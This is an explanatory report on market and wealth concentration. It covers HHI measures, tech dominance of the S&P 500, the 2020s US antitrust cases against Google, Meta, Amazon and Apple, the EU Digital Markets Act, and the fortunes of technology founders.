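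Counting imports can also shrink the measured rise in concentration. Covarrubias and colleagues found that in the manufacturing industries most exposed to imports, the top eight firms' share of domestic production rose by 6.7 percentage points from 1997 to 2012, but by only 1.6 points once they counted imports.

Workers care about how many employers there are nearby. Autor, Patterson and Van Reenen (2023), in *Local and National Concentration Trends in Jobs and Sales*, calculated the HHI for each detailed industry in each county and compared it with the national figure. The averages were:

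| Average HHI | 1992 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| National, sales | 440 | 670 |
| National, employment | 250 | 420 |
| County, sales | 4,120 | 4,460 |
| County, employment | 3,330 | 3,100 |

Local employment concentration fell by 7 percent because jobs moved from manufacturing, where a county often has only one or two employers in a given industry, to services, where it usually has many. If every industry had kept its 1992 share of jobs, local employment concentration would have risen by 9 percent. Because output per worker grew faster in manufacturing, sales moved out of the sector more slowly than jobs did, too slowly to bring down local sales concentration.

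The fall is less reassuring for someone who can't easily change industries. A machinist whose county has lost one of its two machine shops has fewer employers to choose from, even if many restaurants have opened there. An earlier study of a commercial database found that local sales concentration had fallen too. Autor, Patterson and Van Reenen attribute the disagreement to that database, which often estimates a firm's sales from its number of employees and covers very large firms poorly.

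### One example in which all the findings hold

Suppose a country has four identical towns. Each has one factory, the only one in its industry in that town, and ten independent restaurants of equal size. The factory accounts for half of the town's workers and sales, and the restaurants account for the other half.

Twenty years later, two national chains have opened in every town, replacing four of its ten restaurants. Each chain has 20 percent of restaurant sales, and the six remaining independents have 10 percent each. The factory now produces half the town's sales with only 20 percent of the workers. Only one restaurant per town used to serve breakfast, but now both chains do too, and the three share that business equally. The chains buy more cheaply and have a markup of 1.5, while the independents' markup is still 1.1.

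| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National HHI for restaurants | 250 | 950 |
| Local HHI for sales, average of both industries | 5,500 | 5,700 |
| Local HHI for employment, average of both industries | 5,500 | 3,120 |
| HHI for breakfast in each town | 10,000 | 3,333 |
| Average restaurant markup | 1.10 | 1.26 |

The local restaurant HHI rises from 1,000 to 1,400. The average for employment falls from 5,500 (0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × 1,000) to 3,120 (0.2 × 10,000 + 0.8 × 1,400). So national concentration, local sales concentration and markups have risen, while product concentration and local employment concentration have fallen.

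The table does not show whether the diners are better off. The figures would be the same whether the chains won customers with lower prices or signed exclusive leases on the best sites.

### Concentration in the stock market

The S&P 500 is an index of about 500 large American companies, weighted by market value. Technology's share of the index peaked at about a third in 2000, during the dot-com bubble. By June 2026 it was well above that, according to The Business Times' *US tech stocks' market dominance presents new risks* (2026). This share understates the industry's weight because it excludes Alphabet and Meta, which are officially classified under communication services, and Amazon, which is grouped with retailers and carmakers.

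The investment researcher Jim Bianco used a wider definition in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (October 2026). He counted 41 companies related to AI, which together made up 48.68 percent of the index's value. That was higher than every earlier peak in his comparison except the railway boom of the nineteenth century. The financial historians Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton put railways at 63 percent of the American stock market's value in 1900, a share that has since fallen to less than 1 percent.

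The comparison somewhat overstates how large the current group is relative to earlier ones, because Bianco substituted a longer list of current companies in a Bank of America chart but left the earlier episodes unchanged. His 41 companies include eight electric utilities and four makers of capital equipment, whose shares have risen with the demand for data centres. Such a list can show how much of the stock market depends on one theme, but it does not identify firms that dominate a market together, and several of the 41 compete with each other.

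Nor does a high stock-market value establish market power. A share is a claim on future profit, and in the simplest model

value = next year's profit ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

At a discount rate of 8 percent, a company that will earn $10 billion next year is worth $200 billion if investors expect its profits to grow 3 percent a year, and $500 billion if they expect 6 percent. The company with the higher expected growth need not have a larger market share or a higher markup. A fall in interest rates would also raise its value by a larger percentage, because more of its profit lies far in the future. The profit might come from lower costs, sales abroad or a new product, as well as from a lack of rivals.

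Kurz instead estimates that expected monopoly profits accounted for 75 percent of the value of American shares in 2019. His narrow definition of capital inflates this figure too. Investors' expectations of profit can also be wrong. Cisco, which makes the equipment that directs internet traffic, was briefly the most valuable company in the world in March 2000. It remained the leader in its market, as investors had expected, but they had badly overestimated its future profits, and its shares lost more than four-fifths of their value in under three years.

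### How few firms create most of the wealth

Shareholders' gains over time are even more concentrated than the stock market's value at any one moment. In *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (2018), Hendrik Bessembinder, a finance professor at Arizona State University, calculated how much more shareholders gained from about 25,000 companies listed in the United States between 1926 and 2016 than they would have earned on short-term government debt. The total was about $35 trillion. The best 4 percent of companies accounted for all of it, because the gains and losses of the other 96 percent cancelled out. Ninety companies produced over half of the total, and five (Exxon Mobil, Apple, Microsoft, General Electric and IBM) produced a tenth.

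Compounding and luck can produce this pattern, so it does not prove that a few dominant firms take everything. Suppose a share is equally likely to rise 60 percent or fall 40 percent each year, for an average gain of 10 percent. Four shares that start at $100 and meet every combination of good and bad years end the second year at $256, $96, $96 and $36. Their combined gain is $84, with one share gaining $156 and the other three losing $72 between them, although all four started with the same prospects. The gap grows far larger over ninety years.

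Market power can help a firm join the 4 percent, and Microsoft and IBM both had a lot of it. But gains would be just as concentrated in an economy without monopolies, as long as some firms did much better than others and shareholders kept their shares. The result is therefore stronger evidence about how people become very rich than about how competitive markets are. Someone who keeps a large stake in one of the few big winners can become far richer than someone who owns a little of every firm.

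## The antitrust cases against Google and Meta, 2019 to 2026

National averages cannot show how a particular firm keeps its lead, but a court can make its executives testify and hand over internal documents. In 2019 the Department of Justice and the FTC divided the largest technology companies between them and began to investigate. The Department of Justice took Google and Apple, and the FTC took Amazon and Facebook, now Meta. Five lawsuits followed:

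| Case | Filed | Did the company break the law? | Breakup the government wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google search | October 2020 | Yes (August 2024) | Sale of Chrome, and possibly Android | Refused, September 2025 |
| Meta | December 2020 | No (November 2025) | Sale of Instagram and WhatsApp | Never reached |
| Google advertising technology | January 2023 | Yes (April 2025) | Sale of its ad exchange, and possibly its ad server | Refused, September 2026 |
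| Amazon | September 2023 | Trial still ahead | | |
| Apple | March 2024 | Trial still ahead | | |

### Google's search monopoly

Section 2 of the Sherman Act allows a firm to hold a monopoly it won with a better product, but forbids it to gain or keep one by shutting rivals out. In August 2024 Judge Mehta ruled that Google had broken this law in two markets, general search and the text ads that appear with search results. Google did so through contracts that made it the exclusive default search engine on most phones and browsers, which covered about half of American searches. Another 20 percent went through Chrome, where Google sets its own default.

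Several witnesses described search as a market that discouraged new competitors. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called it the "biggest no fly zone" for Silicon Valley's investors. Sridhar Ramaswamy, who had run Google's advertising business before he founded a rival search engine, testified that Google's payments "basically freeze the ecosystem in place". An Apple executive did not dispute that the payments discouraged Apple from building a search engine. A year after the ruling, the US District Court for the District of Columbia noted in its *Memorandum Opinion* of September 2, 2025, that no rival had taken share from Google and no new competitor had entered the market.

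Google's lead therefore meets the test for durability in a market. But Mehta also found, and nobody disputed, that Google had the best search engine and had kept improving it. This made it much harder for the government to get a breakup.

### What Mehta ordered

| The government's request | Decision |
|---|---|
| End exclusive contracts | Granted, for Google's AI products as well as search, with default deals limited to one year |
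| Make Google share search data with rivals | Granted in part: some data from its index and on users' behaviour, but none on ads |
| Make Google supply rivals with search results and ads | Granted, largely on ordinary commercial terms |
| End payments for default positions | Refused for now |
| Make Google sell Chrome | Refused |
| Make Google sell Android if competition has not revived in five years | Refused |
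| Make Google show users a choice of search engines | Refused |

The rules last six years. Google had asked for three and the government for up to ten.

In deciding whether to make Google sell Chrome, Mehta applied the stricter test of causation that the Microsoft case set for breakups. After two trials, he could not separate the effects of Google's contracts from those of a good product well enough to order a sale. He added that Google had not used its ownership of Chrome to break the law, that over 80 percent of Chrome's users live outside the United States, and that the browser relies on Google's servers, engineers and security systems.

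A sale might not have changed much. The government's economist, Tasneem Chipty, estimated that it would move 7 percent of searches to rivals. If Google's share fell from 90 to 83 percent, Google alone would still contribute 6,889 points to the HHI.

Chipty predicted that a ban on payments would cause a much larger shift, of up to 31 percent. Mehta thought this figure speculative but agreed that a ban could open the market. An example shows why a ban might work and why he refused to order one. Suppose the default position on one company's phones brings in 1,000 searches. Google earns 10 cents a search and pays the phone maker 40 percent of that, or $40 in total. If a rival became the default, 30 percent of users would switch back to Google, leaving the rival with 700 searches. At 6 cents a search, it would earn $42. To outbid Google, it would have to pay the phone maker more than 95 percent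 of its revenue.

If the law bans Google's payments, the rival can win the default for $10, but the phone maker loses $30. If the phone maker instead keeps Google because its customers prefer it, the phone maker loses the whole $40 and Google saves that amount. Mehta feared both outcomes. Mozilla had testified that losing the revenue could put Firefox out of business, and phone makers had warned of higher prices. Mehta also cited the estimate by Allcott and colleagues that consumers would lose heavily if Bing became the default in every browser. He conceded that continued payments would preserve the forces that had frozen the market, and said he would reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

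### How generative AI entered the decision

No witness at the first trial, in 2023, described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing did. Mehta drew two conclusions from this change.

Investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into companies whose products might replace some searches. The judge thought these companies were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, except possibly Microsoft. They might be able to bid for default positions themselves, so he was more willing to let Google keep paying for them.

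The other was a reason to do more, because Google could use the same kind of contract to put its chatbot, Gemini, on phones and keep rival chatbots off them. The ban on exclusive deals therefore covers Gemini, and AI companies can apply for Google's data. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of December 5, which accompanied the final judgment, limits the rules to AI products for which answering questions on a wide range of topics is a main function. Companies that receive the data must meet security standards and prove every year that they still plan to compete. Mehta named Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI as firms that would qualify easily.

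These conclusions are compatible, since a monopolist would want to exclude a promising rival. But the argument for doing less depends on forecasting, which Mehta admitted was "[n]ot exactly a judge's forte." There was little evidence for the forecast in 2025. Mehta found that Google's American searches had risen by 1.5 to 2 percent since it introduced AI-written answers. People seldom used chatbots to find a particular website, which accounts for nearly 12 percent of Google searches, or to shop, which brings in much of the advertising money.

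The value of the shared data is uncertain too. Allcott and colleagues had predicted that Google's data would raise Bing's share by only about one percentage point. Mehta replied that their study covered desktop computers, where Bing is already about as good as Google. On phones Bing is far worse and had only 1.3 percent of searches, so the data might help it more there. The data might also help small search engines with rare queries, which Google receives far more often than anyone else.

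### The search appeals

Google appealed in January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search*, 2026), and the government and a group of states also appealed in February. Google argues that Apple and Mozilla chose it because it gave their users the best results and brought in the most revenue. In a brief quoted in MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*, it wrote that it had "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square".

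The government no longer seeks a forced sale of Chrome. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) instead challenges Mehta's refusal to ban Google from paying to be the default search engine. It argues that he should first have decided whether a ban was necessary to restore competition, and that he wrongly put other considerations ahead of that aim. State enforcers also asked for a ban. Without one, they wrote, Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

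Both sides asked the appeals court to hear the case as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The court had not set a date when the government filed its final brief on October 21.

The remedies have been slow to start. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Mehta declined to suspend data sharing during the appeal because the sharing was still months away. In October, Google complained that the government's plans for carrying out the order went beyond what the court had intended. More than two years after the ruling against Google, there was no evidence on whether shared data helps a rival win users.

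### Google's advertising tools

The second Google case concerned ads on news sites and other independent websites. When someone opens a page, a program called a publisher ad server selects the ad to show. It can get a bid from an ad exchange, which runs an instant auction among advertisers. Google owned the leading ad server, DFP, and the leading exchange, AdX. It took about 20 percent of what advertisers spent through AdX and had kept that fee steady for years.

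In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, of the federal court in eastern Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally monopolised both markets and illegally tied the two products. Publishers who wanted live bids from AdX had to use DFP. Suppose a website earns $100 a day with DFP and could earn $105 with a better ad server that received the same bids. If switching means losing AdX's live bids, worth $20 a day, the website would earn only $85 with the better server, so it stays with DFP. Brinkema found that publishers used DFP because Google controlled AdX, not because they thought DFP was the better product.

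The government wanted Google to sell AdX, publish the code that chooses the winning ad in DFP, and perhaps sell the rest of DFP later. Brinkema rejected all three in a two-page order on September 2, 2026 (PPC Land, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*). Her full opinion became public two weeks later.

Brinkema imposed rules of conduct instead. AdX must send live bids to rival ad servers, and both AdX and DFP must work with Prebid, a free system for running ad auctions. Google must also share data and stop favouring its own tools in bidding. The US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Again Wins Substantial Relief Against Google* (2026) presents these rules as a victory and adds that Brinkema rejected Google's claim that ending a monopoly is not a proper aim for a remedy.

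She had openly doubted a breakup during the trial. According to Digiday, she asked who could credibly buy the exchange, since an obvious candidate such as Microsoft would face an antitrust review. She also said the market was changing too fast for anyone to know what it would look like in three to five years, and an appeal would probably delay a sale for years. The title of Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* suggests the decision was not difficult for her.

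The new rules directly address the illegal tie. In the example, the website can now move to the better ad server, keep AdX's bids and earn $105. But Google still owns both products, so it gains if the connection to rival ad servers works a little worse than the connection to its own. A sale would have removed that incentive. The rules depend on someone noticing and proving such differences, and Microsoft's slow compliance after 2002 is a reason to expect problems with enforcement. The conduct rules in the search case have also taken a long time, which weakens the argument that a sale would take too long.

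### Meta and the arrival of TikTok

The FTC argued that Facebook had bought Instagram and WhatsApp to get rid of future competitors. The agency had reviewed both purchases at the time and let them go ahead. By the time Judge James Boasberg ruled in November 2025, Meta had owned Instagram for thirteen years.

His ruling depended on which apps compete with Meta's. The FTC said that Meta dominated "personal social networking", in which people share things with friends and family, and that its main American competitor was Snapchat. Meta said it also competed with TikTok and YouTube. If, for example, people spent 80 minutes a day on Meta's apps, 10 on Snapchat, 50 on TikTok and 60 on YouTube, Meta would have 89 percent of the FTC's market, 57 percent if TikTok were included, and 40 percent if YouTube were included as well.

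Boasberg included both TikTok and YouTube in the market, and held that adding TikTok alone would be enough to defeat the FTC's case. He relied on evidence that the apps had become much more alike and that people switched between them when one became unavailable. Americans spent only 17 percent of their time on Facebook and 7 percent of their time on Instagram looking at posts from friends, and much of the rest on videos that an algorithm had picked. When India banned TikTok in 2020, people turned to Meta's apps, and when Meta's services failed in 2021, they turned to TikTok and YouTube. An experiment that Meta commissioned, which paid people to stay off its apps, also found evidence of switching.

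This is good evidence that the apps compete for people's spare time, but weaker evidence that TikTok can replace Facebook for keeping up with relatives. Someone who can't open Instagram for an afternoon may watch TikTok without seeing it as a substitute for news of a cousin's wedding. An outage is also a much bigger change than the small decline in quality used in the hypothetical monopolist test. But if friends' posts take up so little of the time people spend on Meta's apps, they can hardly define the market for the whole business.

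The FTC had sued under a law that lets courts stop current or imminent violations, so it had to prove that Meta was a monopolist in 2025. Boasberg did not need to decide whether the company had been one in 2012 or 2020. The ruling is therefore evidence that Meta's position weakened, but it does not settle whether buying Instagram and WhatsApp had protected that position for a decade.

The FTC appealed. In August 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, was among those urging the appeals court not to revive the case, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*.

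### Weak remedies, or markets that had moved on?

Two judges found that Google had broken the law. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, argues that both failed to follow through because they let Google keep the means it had used to break it. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government in both cases. He points out that the Supreme Court has called forced sales the most effective antitrust remedy and has said that hardship to the defendant is no reason to refuse one. He thinks Apple, Samsung and Verizon would survive without Google's money.

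Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* takes nearly the opposite view. It accepts that data sharing and fairer access to default placements should in theory help other search engines, but doubts that any firm still wants to challenge Google with a traditional search engine when it could build an AI product.

The two readings fit different cases. Meta's market had clearly changed, and Vaheesan's complaint about unpunished violations does not apply there because the court found no violation. In the search case, Mehta said that Google was still dominant and that chatbots were not close to replacing it. He refused to order the sale of Chrome mainly because of doubts about causation and about whether the remedy fit the violation. AI mattered more to his decision on payments. Vaheesan is right that Apple could manage without Google's money, but Mozilla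 might not.

His argument is strongest in advertising technology. The Supreme Court decision he relies on concerned a company that had bought shares in another, and Mehta distinguished it from the search case partly for that reason. Google built Chrome itself, but it acquired DFP by buying the advertising company DoubleClick in 2008. Selling part of that business would have been closer to a traditional antitrust remedy, although Brinkema had not found the purchase itself illegal.

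Slow courts also make it more likely that a market will have changed before a case is decided. The search case took five years from complaint to final judgment, and the contracts had been in place for more than a decade. A dominant firm can collect the profits throughout and then cite whatever new technology has appeared as evidence that the market has changed.

### The Amazon and Apple trials

The FTC accuses Amazon of punishing independent sellers who offer lower prices on other websites, and of pressing them to use its warehouses if they want their goods to qualify for Prime delivery. The FTC defines one of the markets in the case as "online superstores", which leaves out physical shops and websites that sell only one kind of product. Amazon says it competes with all of these and accounts for a small part of retail sales. The judge set the trial for February 2027.

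The Department of Justice accuses Apple of restricting apps and devices that would make it easier to leave the iPhone, such as messaging services, smartwatches and digital wallets that work equally well with Android. This resembles the Microsoft case, which concerned Netscape and Java, software that might have let PC users leave Windows. The government puts Apple's share of American revenue from high-end smartphones at over 70 percent. Apple's worldwide share is far lower, so this case may also depend on how the court defines the market. In June 2025 a judge in New Jersey refused to dismiss the case.

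### Europe's Digital Markets Act

The European Union's Digital Markets Act lets regulators impose rules on large technology companies without having to define a market or prove harm. A company is normally a "gatekeeper" under the act if it has either a market value of at least €75 billion or yearly European revenue of at least €7.5 billion, and also runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. The first six gatekeepers were Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft, which have had to follow the rules since March 2024. Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide revenue, but the first two, in April 2025, were far smaller. Regulators fined Apple €500 million for stopping app developers from directing customers to cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta €200 million over the choice it gave users about personalised ads.

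The law has changed what companies offer more than it has changed what people use. Apple now allows other app stores on iPhones in the EU and asks users to choose a browser. Mozilla reported that daily use of Firefox on iPhones then roughly doubled in Germany and France, but from a very low level. Google stopped linking directly to its own maps from search results. Louis-Daniel Pape and Michelangelo Rossi found in a 2024 paper that people responded by searching for Google Maps by name, with no clear gain for its competitors.

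Lower fees have not brought noticeably lower prices either. A 2025 study by the consulting firm Analysis Group found that developers left prices unchanged or raised them on about nine in ten products after Apple cut its commissions in Europe. Apple paid for the study, which covered only a few months. The savings also went to developers, whom the law was partly meant to help.

The Act also requires Google to share search data, so Europe has had a version of Mehta's main remedy since 2024. DuckDuckGo complained that Google's privacy filters removed about 99 percent of the queries in this data, including most of the rare ones that a small search engine needs. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google must share and whether AI chatbot providers may receive it.

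## Who became rich, and whether the fortunes last

Most of the largest American fortunes came from shares that founders kept, and very little came from salaries. A founder starts out owning a large part of a company that is worth almost nothing. To grow, the company sells new shares to venture capitalists, who invest in young firms with money from pension funds, universities and wealthy families. It also gives shares to employees as part of their pay. If the company does well, it may hold an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange, after which the founder can easily sell shares too.

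Every batch of new shares makes the old ones a smaller part of the whole. Investors call this dilution:

new stake = old stake × (1 − part of the company that the new shareholders receive)

Here is how it might go for one of two founders who start with half the company each:

| Stage | New shareholders receive | Founder's stake | Company's value | Value of founder's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | | 50 percent | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
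| First investors and employees | 30 percent | 35 percent | $10 million | $3.5 million |
| Second round | 20 percent | 28 percent | $100 million | $28 million |
| Third round | 15 percent | 23.8 percent | $1 billion | $238 million |
| Public offering | 10 percent | 21.4 percent | $10 billion | $2.14 billion |

A founder can give up more than half of the original stake and still become a billionaire. How much founders give up depends mainly on how much outside money the business needs. Microsoft needed hardly any, and Bill Gates still owned about 45 percent after its 1986 IPO. Mark Zuckerberg had about 28 percent of Facebook just before it went public in 2012. Anthropic needed enormous sums for computing and raised $45.7 billion in a single round in 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, calculated from the company's filing to go public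 that each co-founder owned about 1.4 percent, or roughly 10 percent together. An expensive technology therefore leaves its founders with a smaller share of the gains, though the rest may go to people and companies that were already rich.

Employees often receive stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Someone with options to buy 100,000 shares at $3 each gains nothing if the price stays at $3, and $9.7 million if it reaches $100. Most start-ups' shares never rise that much, so most people who have worked at a start-up ended up with options worth little.

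The United States tax system favors people who hold their shares for a long time, because it taxes the gain on a share only when the owner sells it. A $10 million holding that grows 10 percent a year becomes $174 million after 30 years, and a sale at the top federal rate of 23.8 percent leaves $135 million. If the owner had paid the same rate on each year's gain, only $91 million would be left. An owner who needs cash can borrow against the shares instead of selling. Heirs can then sell without paying income tax on any gain from before the owner's death, although the estate tax may apply. The rules are less favorable to employees who receive shares outright, because the government taxes those shares as wages when the employee gains full ownership, known as vesting.

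### How much the richest Americans own

The richest 1 percent of U.S. households held 32.5 percent of household wealth in mid-2026, according to Federal Reserve data. That was more than the 31.1 percent held by the bottom 90 percent, as the financier Steven Rattner notes in *Buffett, Huang and the Billionaire Era* (2026). In 1989, when the data begin, the top 1 percent held 23 percent and the bottom 90 percent held 39 percent.

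Within the top 1 percent, the richest tenth has pulled away from the rest. This top 0.1 percent, about 137,000 households, held 15 percent of the nation's wealth, or nearly $28 trillion. Its average household had about $204 million, 7.7 times the average for the rest of the top 1 percent, up from 6.2 times at the end of 2019. *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026) attributes the gap largely to what the two groups own. More than half of the top 0.1 percent's assets are in stocks and mutual funds, while the rest of the top 1 percent has more in houses and retirement accounts.

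Technology shares, which drove much of the stock market's rise, may explain this. But the economist Eric Zwick told Osmonbekov that the Fed assumes every group holds the same mix of stocks, so its data can't show whether the very rich own more AI companies than the merely rich do. Billionaire lists are better evidence on that point. Rattner (2026) reported that technology billionaires had gained $845 billion in 2026 by mid-October, more than three times as much as billionaires in all other industries combined.

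Estimates for even smaller groups go back further but are less certain. Rattner writes that, by some measures, the top 0.01 percent (about 26,000 adults with at least $125 million each) held 12.1 percent of American wealth in 2025. That would exceed the peaks of 1916 and 1929 and be nearly five times the 1978 low of 2.5 percent. But it is hard to reconcile with the Fed's figure of 15 percent for the top 0.1 percent, because the other nine-tenths of that group would then hold only about 3 percent. The two figures almost certainly come from different methods.

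The methods differ because Americans don't report their wealth to the tax authorities. The Fed starts from a survey of households. Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, in an influential 2016 paper, instead worked backwards from the investment income on tax returns:

wealth = income from an asset ÷ rate of return on that asset

Estimating wealth from investment income requires assuming a rate of return. If bonds pay 2 percent on average, a person with $1 million in interest appears to own $50 million in bonds, but if rich people hold riskier bonds that pay 5 percent, the true figure is only $20 million. Saez and Zucman estimated that the top 0.1 percent held 22 percent of wealth in 2012. Zwick, with Matthew Smith and Owen Zidar, later allowed for such differences in returns and estimated about 16 percent for 2016, with a much smaller rise since the 1980s. An earlier study of estate tax returns,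 by Saez and Wojciech Kopczuk, found hardly any rise up to 2000.

Researchers also disagree about what to count as wealth. When Sylvain Catherine, Max Miller and Natasha Sarin included the value of future Social Security payments, which matter most to people with few other assets, much of the rise in top wealth shares since 1989 disappeared. This adjustment makes sense for studying who can afford to retire, but less sense for studying power, because people can't sell their future Social Security payments to buy a newspaper or control a company.

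The increase in wealth concentration since the late 1970s appears under most of these methods, and the recent Fed figures also suggest it. The claim that wealth at the very top is now more concentrated than in 1916 or 1929 is weaker, because it depends on comparing two uncertain estimates a century apart.

Nine households held about 15 percent of Silicon Valley's wealth in 2025, according to San Jose State University's Silicon Valley Pain Index. That share depends heavily on where a few people live. When Larry Ellison, a co-founder of the software company Oracle, moved to Hawaii in 2020, his fortune no longer counted toward the valley's total, so wealth there became more evenly distributed even though the remaining residents were no richer.

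### Today's founders and the tycoons of 1918

In 1918, Forbes published a list of the 30 richest Americans, led by John D. Rockefeller, the founder of Standard Oil. Rattner calculates that the four richest Americans of December 2026 have more wealth, relative to the size of the economy, than all 30 had then. The four are Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Larry Page and Michael Dell, and the next four are Sergey Brin, Zuckerberg, Ellison and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. All eight founded technology companies, if Musk's car and rocket companies are counted as such.

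Measuring the largest American fortunes against GDP exaggerates their growth, because total American wealth has grown faster than GDP. The economist Paul Krugman compared the 15 richest Americans of 2025 with the five richest of 1918, to allow for a population that has more than tripled. The modern group was 3.4 times as rich relative to GDP (8.54 against 2.51 percent), but 2.1 times as rich as a share of all American wealth (1.65 against 0.77 percent). Even the smaller ratio is large, though it may overstate the increase because fortunes were easier to hide in 1918.

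Wealth is only part of what made Rockefeller or Henry Ford powerful. The Economist's *Could AI’s leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?* (2026) ranked American tycoons across 11 waves of technology over 150 years, from railways to the internet, with five people for each wave. The ranking combined their personal wealth with the revenue, workforce and market value of their companies at their peak, scaled to the economy or population of the time. It also included The Economist's own judgement of how firmly each tycoon controlled the business.

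Ford ranked first. His fortune, at well over 1 percent of GDP, was smaller than Rockefeller's 1.5 percent, but his company employed about 0.15 percent of all Americans in 1925 and his family owned every share. Bezos ranked fourth, Musk eighth and Zuckerberg eleventh, all three mainly because of businesses other than AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind ranked in the bottom half.

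The AI leaders scored badly because their laboratories have few employees and because none of the three had Ford's control. Workforce size seems a poor measure of their power. Ford's large payroll gave him power over whole towns, but a company whose product does the work of many people may have great influence with a small staff. The ranking also measures past tycoons at their peak, while the AI companies are still young. The Economist concedes this and describes its results as a best estimate from poor data. The ranking is therefore good evidence that the AI leaders do not yet have Ford's kind of power, but weak evidence about how much power they will have.

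### Do the same people stay rich?

Forbes has ranked the 400 richest Americans every year since 1982. Eight men have held first place:

| Richest American | Years | Source of the fortune |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Ludwig | 1982 | Shipping |
| Gordon Getty | 1983–1984 | Oil (inherited) |
| Sam Walton | 1985–1988 | Walmart |
| John Kluge | 1989–1991 | Television and radio |
| Bill Gates | 1992 and 1994–2017 | Microsoft |
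| Warren Buffett | 1993 | Investing |
| Jeff Bezos | 2018–2021 | Amazon |
| Elon Musk | 2022–2026 | Tesla and SpaceX |

Four men topped the list in its first ten years and four in the next 35, so the top place has become harder to lose. The rest of the list changed far more. Robert Arnott, William Bernstein and Lillian Wu found in 2015 that only 34 people from the first list were still on it in 2014, and took this as evidence that great fortunes soon shrink.

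A family can drop off the list while getting richer. In 2025 dollars, the lowest fortune on the list was $250 million in 1982 and $3.8 billion in 2025. To stay on, a family at the bottom of the 1982 list had to increase its wealth by 6.5 percent a year above inflation, after taxes, spending and gifts. At 4 percent a year, it would have had about $1.35 billion in 2025, too little to make the list.

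Turnover at the top can contribute to the concentration of wealth. Suppose a country's four richest people have $10 billion each, out of a national total of $1,000 billion. One of them loses $6 billion, and a newcomer goes from $2 billion to $20 billion, while total wealth stays the same. The original four are now 15 percent poorer as a group, but the top four's share of national wealth has risen from 4 to 5 percent, because the newcomer's $20 billion has replaced a $10 billion fortune.

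Matthieu Gomez, an economist at Columbia University, separated these effects in *Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares* (2023). His method splits the growth of a top group's share into three parts:

- how fast the wealth of the existing members grows, compared with everyone else's
- how much the group gains when richer newcomers push out members who have fallen behind
- the effect of deaths and population growth

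Using the Forbes 400, Gomez found that the arrival of new fortunes accounts for about half of the recent rise in the share of wealth held by the very rich. This weakens a common defence of large fortunes, that inequality matters less if the rich keep changing, because the new fortunes themselves helped raise inequality. It also weakens the opposite story, that inequality rises because the same families pull further ahead each year.

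The pattern fits Bessembinder's finding that a few companies produce most shareholder gains, since the founder of one of them can become richer than hundreds of people with older fortunes in a few years. Zwick suspects that the recent split within the top 1 percent comes from specific economic shocks and may not be permanent.

A founder's death is a harder test of whether a fortune lasts, but most of the people who made the largest technology fortunes are still alive. Sam Walton's fortune has lasted since his death in 1992, and by 2025 three of his children were each worth more than $100 billion. Among Silicon Valley's older founders, David Packard and William Hewlett of Hewlett-Packard and Gordon Moore of Intel gave much of their money to foundations. Gates has given away tens of billions of dollars. Buffett, who died at 96 in the week of Rattner's article, had also given away tens of billions,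 or 32 percent of his fortune, and the rest will go to his children's foundations. In such cases the family no longer owns the money but may still decide how to spend it.

Other founders have given much less so far. Rattner puts Huang's donations at $200 million and Musk's at $500 million, not counting money they have put into private foundations. Gates did most of his giving after he stopped running Microsoft, and Huang and Musk still run their companies, so it is too early to say how long their fortunes will stay in private hands.

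### How much of an innovation's value its makers keep

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won the Nobel prize, estimated in 2004 that innovators keep about 2.2 percent of the value their innovations create for society. He compared productivity with profits above a normal return in American business from 1948 to 2001. Most of the gains from rising productivity reached customers through lower prices. If innovators had kept most of them, profits would have risen much more.

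In his estimate, innovators keep about 7 percent of the gains at first, and imitation then erodes their extra profits by about 20 percent a year. An innovation worth $100 million a year to society forever has a present value of about $1,111 million at a discount rate of 9 percent (chosen here to match his result). The innovator's profits are worth

7 ÷ (0.09 + 0.20) = $24 million

which is 2.2 percent of the total.

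Innovators can make huge fortunes from only 2.2% of the value they create because that share goes to a few shareholders, while the rest is spread over everyone. At that rate, an innovation worth $10 trillion would bring its makers $220 billion, and a founder who owned a fifth of the company would have $44 billion. The remaining $9.78 trillion would come to about $29,000 for each of 340 million Americans. Most of them might not notice it, since it would arrive over decades as slightly better or cheaper products.

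The figure is an average for the whole economy, so it can't show what any one founder kept or deserved. It also comes from a period that ended before Google and Facebook went public. Network effects and default settings can hold imitators back, which slows the erosion of profits. If profits eroded by 5 percent a year instead of 20, the innovator's share in the example would double to 4.5 percent. Some profits also come from keeping rivals out, as the courts found in the cases against Microsoft and Google. Those profits are partly a transfer from customers, so they don't measure new value.

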